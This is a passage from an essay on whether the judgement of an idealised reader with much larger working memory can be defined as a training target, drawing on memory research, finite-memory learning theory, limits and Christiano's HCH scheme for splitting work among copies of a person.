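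DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *When and how less is more*, repeated the experiment with 16 students who had scored in the top quarter on working memory tests and 14 in the bottom quarter. They recorded how many attempts the students needed to get eight, and then sixteen, correct answers in a row. Each problem ended after 208 attempts, and students who hadn't succeeded by then received a score of 208.

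| Average number of attempts | Eight in a row | Sixteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easily stated rule, more memory | 16 | 27 |
| Easily stated rule, less memory | 24 | 35 |
| Combination, more memory | 97 | 168 |
| Combination, less memory | 73 | 201 |

On the combination problems, the students with less memory reached eight correct answers in a row sooner, but those with more memory reached sixteen sooner, and many of the students with less memory can't have reached sixteen. DeCaro and colleagues worked out from each student's answers which strategy they were probably using. The students with less memory used rules about a single feature 51% of the time, compared with 36% for those with more memory. They used the correct combination for 13% of their answers, compared with 22%, and only the students with more memory steadily increased their use of it. So the students with less memory were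 sticking to a simple rule that was good enough, rather than learning automatically as the first paper had supposed.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people with more memory use different strategies, but it comes from 30 students at the extremes of the range. In *Working Memory Capacity and Categorization* (2011), Stephan Lewandowsky tested 113 people and reached a different conclusion. They learned six kinds of category, from ones that depend on a single feature to ones learned more or less item by item. People with more capacity did better on all six, and a single ability could account for performance on all of them.

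A larger study, *Whichever way you choose to categorize, working memory helps you learn* (2012), looked at two tasks that people could solve with more than one strategy. Among its 173 participants, working memory predicted how fast people learned but not which strategy they used. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* reports a link between working memory and whether people learn a general rule or remember particular examples, but *Individual differences in category learning: Memorization versus rule abstraction* reports no such link.

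The larger studies make it hard to argue that more memory generally changes how people learn categories. DeCaro and colleagues' result may depend on their task, which had an easy rule that was usually, but not always, right. People judging testimony can often use a rule like that. "Believe what many witnesses agree on" is usually right, but it fails in the van example if most of the witnesses are repeating what the neighbour told them.

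### People whose memory became much larger

A few people have far exceeded the normal span. The best-known is S.F., a student whom Ericsson, Chase and Faloon studied in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). He started with an ordinary span of seven digits. With more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he became able to repeat 79 digits after hearing them once.

S.F. was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was then close to the world record for the mile. He remembered groups that didn't work as times in other ways, such as ages. He then combined the groups into larger ones so that he could recall them in order. When the researchers gave him digits that he couldn't turn into running times, his span fell almost to where it had started. With letters, he could still remember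 only about six.

So practice gave S.F. much larger chunks but not more of them, and his improvement depended on what he already knew about running. A lawyer might learn to remember a long file in the same way, by storing whole statements as "the usual alibi" or "a grudge between neighbours". But the lawyer has to compare details across statements, whereas S.F. did not have to compare digits across running times. A label like "the usual alibi" may leave out a detail that the comparison needs, such as the broken tail light.

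The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a more extreme case in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*, which appeared in English in 1968. Luria studied a man he called S., Solomon Shereshevsky, for almost thirty years and found no clear limit to what he could remember. S. turned words and numbers into vivid images and could often recall a list many years later. But he had trouble understanding abstract ideas, figures of speech and the sense of a passage, because each word called up an image that distracted him from the rest. Luria once gave him a table of numbers whose first row was 1 2 3 4, whose second was 2 3 4 5, and so on. S. memorised it image by image and didn't notice the pattern.

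S. is weak evidence that unlimited working memory would harm the reader of the 400 statements. He was one unusual man, and his exceptional ability was storing and retrieving things over long periods, which depends on long-term memory rather than working memory. His images may also have caused both his memory and his difficulties, so a larger memory without the images might do no harm. Still, his case shows that a person can remember a great deal of material without seeing how it fits together.

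The most relevant evidence for ordinary people comes from training programmes in which they practise demanding memory tasks for several weeks. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. Training improved performance on memory tasks, especially those similar to the tasks practised. But the trained groups showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on some other activity.

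Not all reviews agree. Au and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*, combined 20 studies of n-back training and found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or three to four IQ points, on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Critics replied that much of the gain came from studies where the comparison group did nothing, so some of it might reflect expectations or motivation. Even if the gain is real, it is small, and a higher score on a reasoning test doesn't show whether people are reasoning differently. If training mostly teaches people to do particular tasks, as Melby-Lervåg and colleagues' results suggest, these studies didn't enlarge working memory enough to test how a larger one would affect reasoning.

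### Limits that may help people learn

If a person had a larger memory from birth, it would affect what they learned as well as how they used that knowledge. Some psychologists think that a small memory helps children learn language. Elissa Newport argued this in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), drawing on research with deaf adults who began learning American Sign Language at birth, between the ages of four and six, or after twelve. All had used it for decades, but those who started later were less consistent in using the parts that make up its complex signs.

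Newport suggested that children learn language better than adults because they take in less. Suppose an adult notices four components of a sign and four aspects of its meaning. Any group of one or more components might express any group of one or more aspects, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairings to consider. A child who notices only two of each has 3 × 3 = 9, and is more likely to find the small pairings from which the language is built. But children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, so comparing them can't by itself show that memory is responsible.

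Jeffrey Elman tested the idea on a neural network in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). The network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, some of which had clauses inside other clauses. It failed to learn the language when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman first erased its memory every three or four words and then gradually lengthened the interval. The short memory seemed to make the network learn simple patterns first, which it could then build on to learn the complicated ones.

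Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, they report that similar networks learned well from complicated sentences from the beginning. Starting with simple sentences made learning worse, especially when the language resembled English in restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They argued that such networks learn short-range patterns first even without an imposed limit. They also suspected that Elman's network had failed because its connections were too weak at the start of training.

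Wang and colleagues cite work in which a constrained memory improves how language models learn language. One such result comes from Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*. They trained models on about as much text as a child might encounter, and in some of the models the memory of earlier words faded. Those models predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar. Unlike Elman's network, they kept the limit throughout training, so the result is evidence that a memory limit helps learning, but not that outgrowing the limit does.

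The fading memory made the models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so it did not make them more like people in every respect. This result fits poorly with Oh and Linzen's proposal, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, to give language models more human-like memory so that they predict reading better. But Oh and Linzen cite other experiments in which limiting a model's access to earlier words did improve its predictions, so the effect probably depends on how the model forgets.

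These findings make it unsafe to assume that a person born with an enormous working memory would learn everything an ordinary person learns and more, though they don't establish that such a person would learn language badly or fail to learn how rumours spread. Like He and Wu's controllers with spare capacity, a reader who could remember every case they had heard about might have less reason to form general views about witnesses. Adding the memory in adulthood avoids this problem.

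### The gap between four chunks and four hundred statements

These experiments either studied people whose working memory was close to ordinary or changed something other than working memory. The students in the top and bottom quarters on memory tests probably differ by a few chunks at most. They may also differ in attention, motivation and education, so a student whose memory grew might not reason like one who already had more. Distracting people avoids that problem because it changes the capacity available to the same kind of person, but it can only reduce that capacity. The block-copying experiments changed access to information, and S.F. changed how he grouped it. Nobody has tested a person who could hold hundreds of separate items in mind at once and think about how they relate.

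Experimenters can't find out what a person would conclude with unlimited working memory by measuring a trend and extending it. In the example with the story and the comparison, an experimenter who tested only up to five chunks could not predict the switch at seven. There might be further switches at 30 or 300, to strategies that nobody uses now because they need more memory than anyone has. For some simple problems, mathematicians can calculate the best rule for a given amount of memory, but nobody can do this for testimony without first deciding what counts as a good judgement. The reader also might not adopt the best rule, since people in the experiments often kept to strategies that had stopped working.

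New strategies would not be a problem for the question of consistency, but the reader with the story and the reader with the comparison can disagree about credibility. The experiments give some reason to think that a large enough increase in memory would move a person from the story to the comparison, but they don't show how large the increase would have to be, or what the person would do with even more memory.

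## Defining the judgement as the limit of steadily increasing memory

It may still be possible to define the enlarged reader's verdict, even though experimenters can't find it by extending a trend. We can imagine an endless series of readers, each with a larger but still finite memory. This avoids assuming that a reader with infinite memory is possible. If the readers' verdicts on the 400 statements eventually settle, the ideal verdict is the one they settle on, which mathematicians call a limit.

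### What it takes for verdicts to settle

For a yes-or-no question, J_m(x) has a limit if the answer stops changing at some capacity M, so that J_m(x) = J_M(x) for every m ≥ M. For example, if readers with room for fewer than 450 statements disagree with each other, but every reader with room for 450 or more finds the account credible, the limit is "credible".

A probability can keep changing as memory increases and still have a limit. L is the limit of J_m(x) if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a capacity M such that |J_m(x) − L| < ε for every m ≥ M. For example, if a reader with capacity m gives the account a probability of 0.7 + 0.2/m, the probability is 0.72 when m is 10 and 0.702 when m is 100. The limit is 0.7, although no reader in the series gives that answer. The same definition works for a penalty measured in months.

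Whether there is a limit can depend on how we ask the question. Suppose the readers' probabilities that the account is true are 0.6, 0.4, 0.55, 0.45, 0.525, 0.475 and so on, approaching 0.5 from alternate sides. These probabilities have a limit, but if we ask the same readers whether the account is more likely true than false, their answers alternate between yes and no forever.

M can also differ between inputs, so even if the verdicts settle for every possible file, there may be no memory size that is enough for all of them.

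Taking a limit settles only how much memory to add. The other four choices in a specification remain open.

### When the extra memory only holds the file

The limit is easy to find if extra memory only lets the reader keep more of the file in mind. Reader A, for example, adds up the weights of as many of the most striking items as they can hold. With room for one item, A's total is 3. As the room grows from two items to ten, the total goes through 5, 7, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −6. The file has only ten items, so the total stays at −6 with any further memory. A's verdict on the account settles earlier, because the total is negative from eight items on.

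The same reasoning applies to any finite file. Suppose the file takes up n units of memory and the reader's method depends only on what they have in mind. Then every reader with at least n units has the same things in mind and reaches the same verdict. If the method involves chance, each verdict has the same probability for all these readers.

Most methods also need workspace. If a method stops on its own after using w units of workspace, every reader with at least n + w units can complete it and will follow the same steps. Checking the order of events by crossing them out is such a method, because the list of events is finite and shrinks with each step. So J_m(x) has a limit when the question is whether the witnesses' claims about timing are consistent.

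This argument fails if the reader keeps thinking until their working memory is full, or if the amount of memory affects which steps they take. Judging credibility may well be like this. People may stop considering a piece of testimony because they can't keep track of any more complications, in which case a reader with more working memory would go further. They don't usually stop because they have completed a procedure.

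Even then, the verdicts may have a limit. In the earlier example, a reader switched from judging the story as a whole to comparing individual reports once they had room for seven chunks. If those are the only two strategies, the reader never has a reason to switch back, since more memory only makes the comparison easier. But if another strategy always becomes worthwhile at a larger capacity, the verdicts may never settle.

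### Guessing the bias of a coin

In one well-understood problem, the best method changes with the size of the memory but the verdicts still converge. An observer watches endless tosses of one coin, which comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. The observer's memory has m states, where a state is everything in memory at one moment, so three binary digits make eight states. After each toss, a fixed rule uses the current state and the result to choose the next state. Each state comes with a guess about which of the two percentages is correct.

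Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest proportion of wrong guesses that any such observer can achieve in the long run. It depends on how strongly a single toss can favour one possibility over the other. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is 1.5 times as likely with the second as with the first. The product of these ratios is γ = 2.25. For two equally likely coins, Hellman and Cover's formula simplifies to

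lowest error = 1/(1 + √(γ^(m−1))) = 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

| Memory states | Lowest possible error | Error of a simple counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 23% | 31% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 3.8% |

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain why no rule can do better. For each state, we can divide the share of time the observer spends in it when the coin favours heads by the share when it favours tails. If we order the states by this ratio, it grows by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, and so by at most γ^(m−1) from the first to the last. Therefore, if an observer is wrong a proportion e of the time with either coin, (e/(1 − e))² ≥ 1/γ^(m−1). With four states, the odds of a wrong guess are at least 1 to 1.5³, or 1 to 3.375, so the error is at least about 23%.

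To get close to this, the observer uses a saturable counter, as Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) call it in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*. The states form a row, and the observer moves one place up after heads and one place down after tails. At the top they guess that the coin favours heads, and at the bottom that it favours tails. At either end, they move back after a contrary toss only with a tiny probability, so they spend almost all their time at the ends, where their guesses are most reliable. The simple counter in the table moves back after every contrary toss, so it spends more time in the middle.

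An observer with unlimited memory would instead count the heads and tails and guess according to which was ahead. Counting is a poor use of a small memory. Keeping track of the number of tosses and heads for up to 100 tosses takes 5,151 states, and guessing from the final count is wrong about 2.2% of the time. Hellman and Cover's method can reduce the error to about 1.7% with 11 states, though it may need far more tosses.

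An observer with eight memory states ignores most of the evidence against their current guess, while an observer with unlimited memory counts all of it. Someone who scaled up the first observer's habits would not predict the second's. Yet as the first observer's memory grows, the chance that the two give the same verdict approaches 100%.

Hellman and Cover also found that there is generally no best rule for a given amount of memory. In the example with four states, an observer can always do slightly better by moving back from the ends less often, but one who never moved back would be stuck at whichever end they reached first. This is similar to Lewis's objection to the Limit Assumption, in which there is always a closer world. Here, though, the error still has a definite lower limit, which observers can approach as closely as they like.

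The verdicts converge even between observers who use very different rules. The saturable counter needs a source of chance, such as a die, to decide when to move back. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that, for any memory size, there are problems where an observer who uses chance is almost always right with just two states, while one who doesn't is hardly better than a coin flip even with the whole memory. But according to Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, for each problem a fixed number of extra bits of memory more than makes up for the lack of chance. As memory grows, those extra bits become a negligible part of it.

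What counts as memory also matters. If the observer can consult a clock that counts the tosses, and the clock isn't treated as part of their memory, three states are enough to make the error as small as they like. Berg and colleagues describe an early version by Thomas Cover that uses four states. The observer looks alternately for unbroken runs of heads and of tails, and changes their guess only on completing a run. The clock tells them how long the next run has to be. The required length increases slowly, at a rate chosen so that runs favouring the truth keep occurring forever while misleading ones eventually stop. Berg and colleagues exclude clocks outside the observer's memory because a clock that never stops counting needs unlimited memory of its own.

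The reader of the witness statements can use page numbers and a calendar as clocks. Whether these count as memory matters a great deal when the reader has only a few memory states, but it doesn't matter in the limit, where observers with and without a clock both reach the right answer.

### Why the coin is an easy case

The observers agree in the limit because there is a correct answer and the tosses keep supplying evidence for it. The chance of heads doesn't have to be the same on every toss. Managoli and Prabhakaran let an opponent who can see the observer's memory choose it before each toss. Suppose the opponent must keep it at 60% or above if the right answer is "heads", and at 40% or below if it is "tails". Their results imply that the lowest error the observer can guarantee is the same as with a coin whose chance of heads is fixed at 60% or 40%.

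But the opponent can't make the evidence point the wrong way on average, whereas a mistaken source can in the fire case. If the neighbour was mistaken about the van, twenty witnesses who repeat the neighbour's story all support the same wrong conclusion. A reader who treated each statement as a toss of the coin would become more confident in that conclusion with every one, and extra memory would not help unless it led them to notice the common source.

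The tosses also never run out, whereas the file has 400 statements. With only ten tosses, even an observer who remembers all of them is wrong about 27% of the time. Increasing an observer's memory would still lead to a limit, but that limit would be the best guess from ten tosses, which can be wrong.

Hellman and Cover's formula also describes observers who use their memory about as well as possible, whereas J_m(x) describes a particular person, who may not. Oommen (1984), in *On the Futility of Arbitrarily Increasing Memory Capabilities of Stochastic Learning Automata*, constructed a family of learning machines to prove that more memory doesn't necessarily make a machine learn better. A person who resembles those machines, such as Reader B, who ignores dull evidence on principle, could have a limit that is no better than their present verdict.

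### A reader who keeps changing sides

Suppose that a reader uses each extra unit of workspace to consider one more objection, and that each objection reverses their verdict. With one unit, they notice that thirty witnesses agree about the van, and believe the account. With two, they realise that the witnesses could have invented the van together. With three, they notice that the reports differ in small ways, as honest reports usually do. With four, they realise that careful liars would include small differences. With five, they doubt that such careful liars would have left in the remark about the neighbour. With six, they wonder whether the liars left it in for exactly that reason.

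The file is finite, but this line of thought never has to end, because the reader can always ask whether the liars anticipated the previous step. J_m(x) is "credible" when m is odd and "not credible" when m is even, so it has no limit, even though each reader in the series has a definite verdict and we could predict all of them perfectly. The same could happen with levels of consultation instead of units of memory, as in HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), where a person can question copies of themselves who can do the same in turn.

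Averaging the verdicts gives a limit of 50% here, because half of these readers believe the account, but none of them is undecided, so that number isn't any reader's opinion. In some other series, the average has no limit. If one reader believes the account, the next two reject it, the next four believe it, the next eight reject it, and so on, the proportion of believers keeps swinging between about a third and two-thirds.

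The reader's verdicts would settle if the reader gave less weight to each new objection. Suppose the reader begins at a probability of 0.5, the agreement among witnesses raises it by 0.4, and each later thought moves it half as far as the one before, in the opposite direction. The probabilities run 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.75, 0.775 and so on, with a limit of about 0.77. Both versions of the reader have the same thoughts in the same order, and differ only in how much weight they give the later ones. A person who can hold only four chunks in memory may never reach the sixth objection, so their past verdicts probably won't show which version they are.

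### When the answer depends on what grows first

A limit can also exist along every route we try but differ from one route to another. Let s be the number of slots in a reader's memory and c the number of statements they can pack into one chunk. More slots help them keep details such as the tail light separate, which makes them more inclined to believe the account, but they become less inclined to believe it with larger chunks, because they then group the witnesses by who knew whom. Suppose they therefore give the account a probability of s/(s + c).

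A reader with four slots and four statements per chunk gives it a probability of 0.5. If we keep four statements per chunk and increase the slots to 36 and then 396, the probability rises to 0.9 and then 0.99, with a limit of 1. If we keep four slots and increase the chunks to 36 and then 396 statements, it falls to 0.1 and then 0.01, with a limit of 0. If we increase both but always keep three times as many slots as statements per chunk, it stays at 0.75. Other ratios can give any limit between 0 and 1.

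The total number of statements the reader can hold is s × c, and in all these cases it grows without end. So "the limit as memory increases" doesn't refer to anything until we specify a route. Allowing only slots to grow would give a single answer, but that answer would depend on our decision. The limit is determinate only if it exists and is the same along every reasonable route. Long addition meets this condition, because the clerk can finish the same sum with either more slots or larger chunks.

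Game theorists have found a real example of this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. If the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both should defect in the last one. Neither then has any reason to keep the other's goodwill by cooperating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own, and in every equilibrium of this game both players defect in every round.

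*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, showed that limits on the players' memories can make cooperation possible. For example, suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and each player has at least two memory states but fewer than 100. Both begin by cooperating and then copy the other's previous move. The only way to do better against a player who copies is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains one point. But counting to the last round takes 100 states, which neither player has, so copying is an equilibrium in which both cooperate to the end.

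A player with 100 states can count the rounds, and copying stops being an equilibrium, but cooperation is still possible. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, long enough games have equilibria very close to full cooperation even when the number of states is the square of the number of rounds, or any other fixed power of it. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, researchers usually get such machines to cooperate by having them follow a pattern so complicated that it takes up all their memory, and occasional errors make the pattern collapse. Cooperation is certain to disappear only when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Once players have e^(cT) states for T rounds, where c depends on the game, they have the same equilibria as players with no limit on their states.

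So if the number of rounds is fixed and memory grows, cooperation eventually disappears. If memory is fixed at two states or more and the number of rounds grows, cooperation remains possible. When both grow, the result depends on how fast each grows. Neyman's theorems concern equilibria between players, not one person's judgement. They also don't predict what the players will do, because constant defection is also an equilibrium however small their memories are. But they show that asking what happens "with unlimited memory" can be ambiguous when something else is also unlimited, as the length of the reader's file might be.

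### A limit that nobody can recognise

Even when the verdicts settle, we may be unable to tell that they have. Two papers made this precise for computers. An ordinary algorithm gives one answer and stops. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that keep guessing forever, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if all the guesses after some point are the same and correct. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, described the same idea as a procedure that may "change its mind" any finite number of times. Someone who always trusts the procedure's latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but will never be sure that they have made the last one.

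One example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, but we can answer it in the limit. We run the program, guess "it never stops" while it runs, and change the guess to "it stops" if it does. We change the guess at most once, and the final guess is always right. But if the program is still running after a year, we don't know whether "it never stops" is the final guess.

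Putnam showed that this method can answer exactly the questions an ordinary algorithm could answer if it could also look up whether any given program stops. So even if we had a formula for every J_m(x), there might be no general way to calculate the limit.

Knowing the maximum number of times the answer can change would help a little. Putnam considered procedures that change their answer at most k times, where k is the same for every input. If k is three, the answer is final once we have seen three changes. After only two, it could still change once more, and we may never find out whether it will.

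Suppose the reader of the witness statements believes the account unless they can think of an innocent explanation that fits every statement. With more working memory, they can consider longer and stranger explanations. If one fits, they change their verdict and never change it back. If none fits, the verdict stays "credible" however much memory is added, but no reader in the series can know that it is final, because none has considered every explanation.

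A judgement can sometimes settle without a large memory. Hirschler and Cover (1975), in *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter of a Coin*, asked whether a coin's probability of heads is a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. No finite number of tosses can determine this, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any irrational one. Yet they found a rule that makes only finitely many mistakes with eight states of memory, though the rule changes over time and so needs a clock. An observer who follows it eventually settles on the right answer, but never knows that this has happened.

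So J_m(x) can have a limit that engineers can't use for training, because they couldn't tell that a verdict was the limit without a proof that it had stopped changing.

### Gödel's remark about developing minds

So far, as memory increases, the reader's way of thinking has either stayed the same or changed according to some rule. Gödel doubted that minds work like that. In a 1972 note, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) quotes in full, he objected to Turing's view that the number of states of mind is finite, because the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more and more precisely and keep acquiring new ones. They have finitely many terms at each stage, but the number of terms, and with it the number of states of mind, might grow towards infinity.

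Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians keep finding stronger axioms about infinite sets. He accepted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

Other logicians were unconvinced. Stephen Kleene called the idea "pie in the sky" and argued that an algorithm's instructions must be fixed and communicable before anyone starts to follow them. Hao Wang thought that the number of states mattered less than whether the mind develops in a computable way. If it does, a computer that modified itself could go through the same stages. Sieg (2020) argues in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Gödel misunderstood Turing's aim, because Turing hadn't claimed that minds can never go beyond mechanical procedures.

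These replies defend Turing's account of calculation, but they do little to show that J_m(x) has a limit. Even if the mind develops in a computable way, its verdicts may never settle, as with the reader who changes sides with every objection. Kleene also requires the instructions to be fixed in advance, and we can't assume that they are when someone is judging testimony.

With room for 400 statements, the reader might form a new concept, such as agreement that comes from a single source without anyone lying. With room for 4,000, they might find several kinds of it and again change how they judge witnesses. If this goes on forever, each reader in the series means something slightly different by "credible", and there is no reason to expect the meaning to settle. But Gödel also thought that people come to understand more precisely the terms they already have. If the reader's idea of credibility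 sharpens without being replaced, their verdicts could converge even while they acquire other concepts without end.

### Whether a long stable range is enough

Judging 400 statements doesn't require a reader with infinite memory, so we might drop the limit and require only that J_m(x) stay the same over a long range of m, for example from the smallest memory that holds the file to one a thousand times larger.

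Besides being convenient, a stable range uses only readers who are at least somewhat closer to the real person. The limit doesn't depend on those readers, because changing any finite number of verdicts in the series leaves it the same. If every reader with room for up to a trillion statements rejected the account and every reader with more room believed it, the limit would be "credible". It is hard to see why the readers with more room should decide what this particular person thinks.

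The stable range has to start high enough. People with room for four or five chunks may well agree about the fire simply because none of them can hold enough of the file to notice the problem with the neighbour. If that counted as a stable range, the reader's actual verdict would already be the ideal one. There could also be several stable ranges with different verdicts. The reader might believe the account with room for 30 to 300 statements, reject it with room for 400 to 4,000, and believe it again with more. Starting the range where the whole file fits, with workspace to think about it, would rule out the first of these ranges but not decide between the other two.

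How long a range is also depends on how we measure it. Suppose a reader with memory m gives the account a probability of m/(m + 1,000). The probability is 0.5 at m = 1,000, 0.52 at 1,100, 0.91 at 10,000 and 0.999 at a million, and its limit is 1. Someone who tested only the hundred memory sizes from 1,001 to 1,100 might think it had nearly settled at about a half. It would be safer to double the memory size for each test, because going from 1,000 to 1,100 is less than a seventh of a doubling, while reaching a million takes about ten doublings.

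A stable range is more convincing when there is a reason for it. If the reader's method ends by itself, we can prove that the verdict won't change after a certain point. If each new thought moves the reader's probability at most half as far as the one before, all future thoughts combined can't move it further than the latest one did. A reader who has just gone from 0.75 to 0.775 will therefore end up between 0.75 and 0.8. Without such a reason, a verdict that has stayed the same for ten doublings might still change at the eleventh.

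For an imitation target, a stable range with a reason behind it seems good enough, and in some ways better than a limit. The judgement of whether the 400 statements are consistent easily meets this standard. To show that the judgement of credibility does too, we would need to know that the reader gives less and less weight to more remote objections, and that readers with more slots and readers with larger chunks reach the same verdict. We can't observe either directly in the real reader, because both involve thoughts too complicated for them to hold in mind.

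## Replacing the enlarged mind with a procedure ordinary people can carry out

An engineer who needs a target for a system to imitate could imagine many readers with ordinary memory instead of one reader with more. Each reader can hold only about four chunks at a time, but together they carry out a procedure that covers all 400 statements, and the procedure's answer is the target. Christiano has proposed two ways to do this. One divides the work among copies of the same person, and the other condenses the material into a text short enough for one person to use.

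### Considered judgement and HCH

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano set out the idea of dividing the work. A person has a few days to answer a question by any normal method, and can also consult an oracle that instantly answers further questions. The oracle gives the answer the same person would have written if they had started with the further question and also had a few days and the same oracle. Christiano calls answers reached this way the person's considered judgement.

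For example, to find out whether White can win from a chess position, the person could go through White's possible moves and ask the oracle whether White wins after each one. Each reply comes from the same person, spending the same few days on a game that is one move shorter. When the position is checkmate, they can answer without help. As long as the game can't go on forever and nobody makes a mistake, the answer to the original question is right, although nobody has looked more than one move ahead.

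*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) gives a shorter version. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH. A commenter, Vaniver, described a sensible way for Hugh to use the machine. If a question is easy enough, Hugh answers it himself. Otherwise he splits it into parts, puts each part to the machine, and combines the replies.

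Suppose the question is whether the account of the fire is credible. The reader at the top might ask one copy who saw the van, another what those witnesses say about it, and a third which witnesses had talked to each other. The third copy doesn't have time to read all 400 statements, so they give 40 to each of ten further copies, and each of those gives four statements to each of ten more. The copies at the bottom write down any sign of contact between witnesses. The copies above them merge the lists and pass them up, and the reader at the top gives a verdict after reading three short reports.

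HCH's answer depends on who the person is, how long each copy has, how many questions each copy can ask, and how many levels there are. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what HCH could do with one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels. That setup would contain 1,111,111,111 people, who would do about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to the general theory of relativity, at least if people could use pointers, which let someone pass on a text without reading it, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

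### When the questions never end

cousin_it also pointed out that the definition only requires HCH's answers to agree with what the person would say after consulting HCH, and that many different sets of answers might pass this test. Christiano accepted this. If a chain of questions can go on forever, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", where H is the person, and anyone who wants to rule out a bad solution has to do some work to exclude it.

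Suppose the machine answers "credible" with probability p. A reader who passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply also answers "credible" with probability p, so every value of p from 0 to 1 fits the definition. A reader who puts the question to three copies and follows the majority answers "credible" with probability 3p² − 2p³, which equals p only when p is 0, ½ or 1. A reader who always contradicts the machine answers "credible" with probability 1 − p, so only ½ fits. Christiano used a theorem of Brouwer's to prove that at least one value always fits. The proof has to let the machine answer at random, because no fixed answer could match that of a reader who always contradicts it.

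Some solutions could be harmful. Arbital's page describes a "virus", an answer that would make anyone who read it repeat it in answer to whatever question they were working on. HCH would satisfy the definition if it gave that answer to every question. Christiano thought this extreme case was unlikely because people can answer some questions without consulting anyone, but he thought surprising answers were more plausible when questions depend on each other in a circle.

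One remedy is to require each question to be smaller than the one it came from, for instance by covering fewer statements. Every chain of questions then ends with someone who answers unaided, and the higher answers follow from the lower ones. Limiting the number of levels also works, but the verdict may then depend on the limit. If the contrary reader believes the account when working alone, HCH accepts it with one level, rejects it with two, and keeps alternating as levels are added. Similarly, J_m(x) may never settle as m grows.

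*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by treating the output of a language model that calls itself as undefined if the chain of calls never returns an answer. Under this rule, a reader who always passed the question on would have no verdict, whereas any verdict would satisfy Christiano's definition.

### Getting training examples

Unlike J_m(x), this target has examples that engineers can produce with real people, without assembling a billion readers. In Christiano's scheme, a prediction algorithm serves as the oracle. For 99% of questions, the algorithm just predicts the person's answer. For the other 1%, the person also works through a training question, consulting the algorithm whenever they would consult the oracle, and the algorithm learns from the recorded answer. If the predictions became perfect, they would match what the person says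 after consulting them, as the definition requires.

If the training questions were random strings of text, almost all would be meaningless, and an algorithm that was right about 99.999% of them might still be wrong about every meaningful one. Christiano solves this by drawing the training questions from the kinds of question that come up while someone is answering other questions.

### What each reader has to pass on

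The contradiction about the van, the alarm and the power cut is a good test of these procedures. Suppose one copy reads that the van left before the alarm and that the alarm came before the power cut, while another reads that the power cut came before the van left. If the reader at the top asks each copy whether its own statements are consistent, both correctly answer yes.

They would give the same replies if the first copy's second statement had put the power cut before the alarm. All three statements could then be true, with the power cut first, then the van, then the alarm. The reader at the top gets the same replies whether or not there is a contradiction, so no amount of thought about them will reveal it. The first copy needs to report that the van left before the power cut, but can leave out the alarm if no statement outside their share mentions it.

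In general, a copy has to report everything their statements imply about the order of any events that also appear in someone else's share, which can be a lot. Suppose both halves of the file mention the same 100 events, 50 inside the warehouse and 50 outside. For each of the 2,500 pairs of an inside and an outside event, the first half of the file might place the inside event first or leave the order open. If the report on the first half omits one of these orderings and the second half has that pair in the opposite order, no one will notice the contradiction.

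Nobody can hold 2,500 claims in mind, but a copy can write them in a file for other copies to examine a little at a time. Christiano's definition of HCH allows questions and answers of up to a gigabyte each. With the complete list, the copies can cross out events one by one, as a single reader with paper would. Each copy does a few steps and passes the list on. HCH can therefore determine whether the claims about timing are consistent, provided the copies pass on lists instead of verdicts.

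Giving every combination of statements to a separate reader would be much less practical. If each reader asks ten questions, the eighth level has ten million readers, not quite enough to cover every set of three statements. The tenth level has a billion, not quite enough for every set of four. The shortest contradiction in the file might involve fifty statements.

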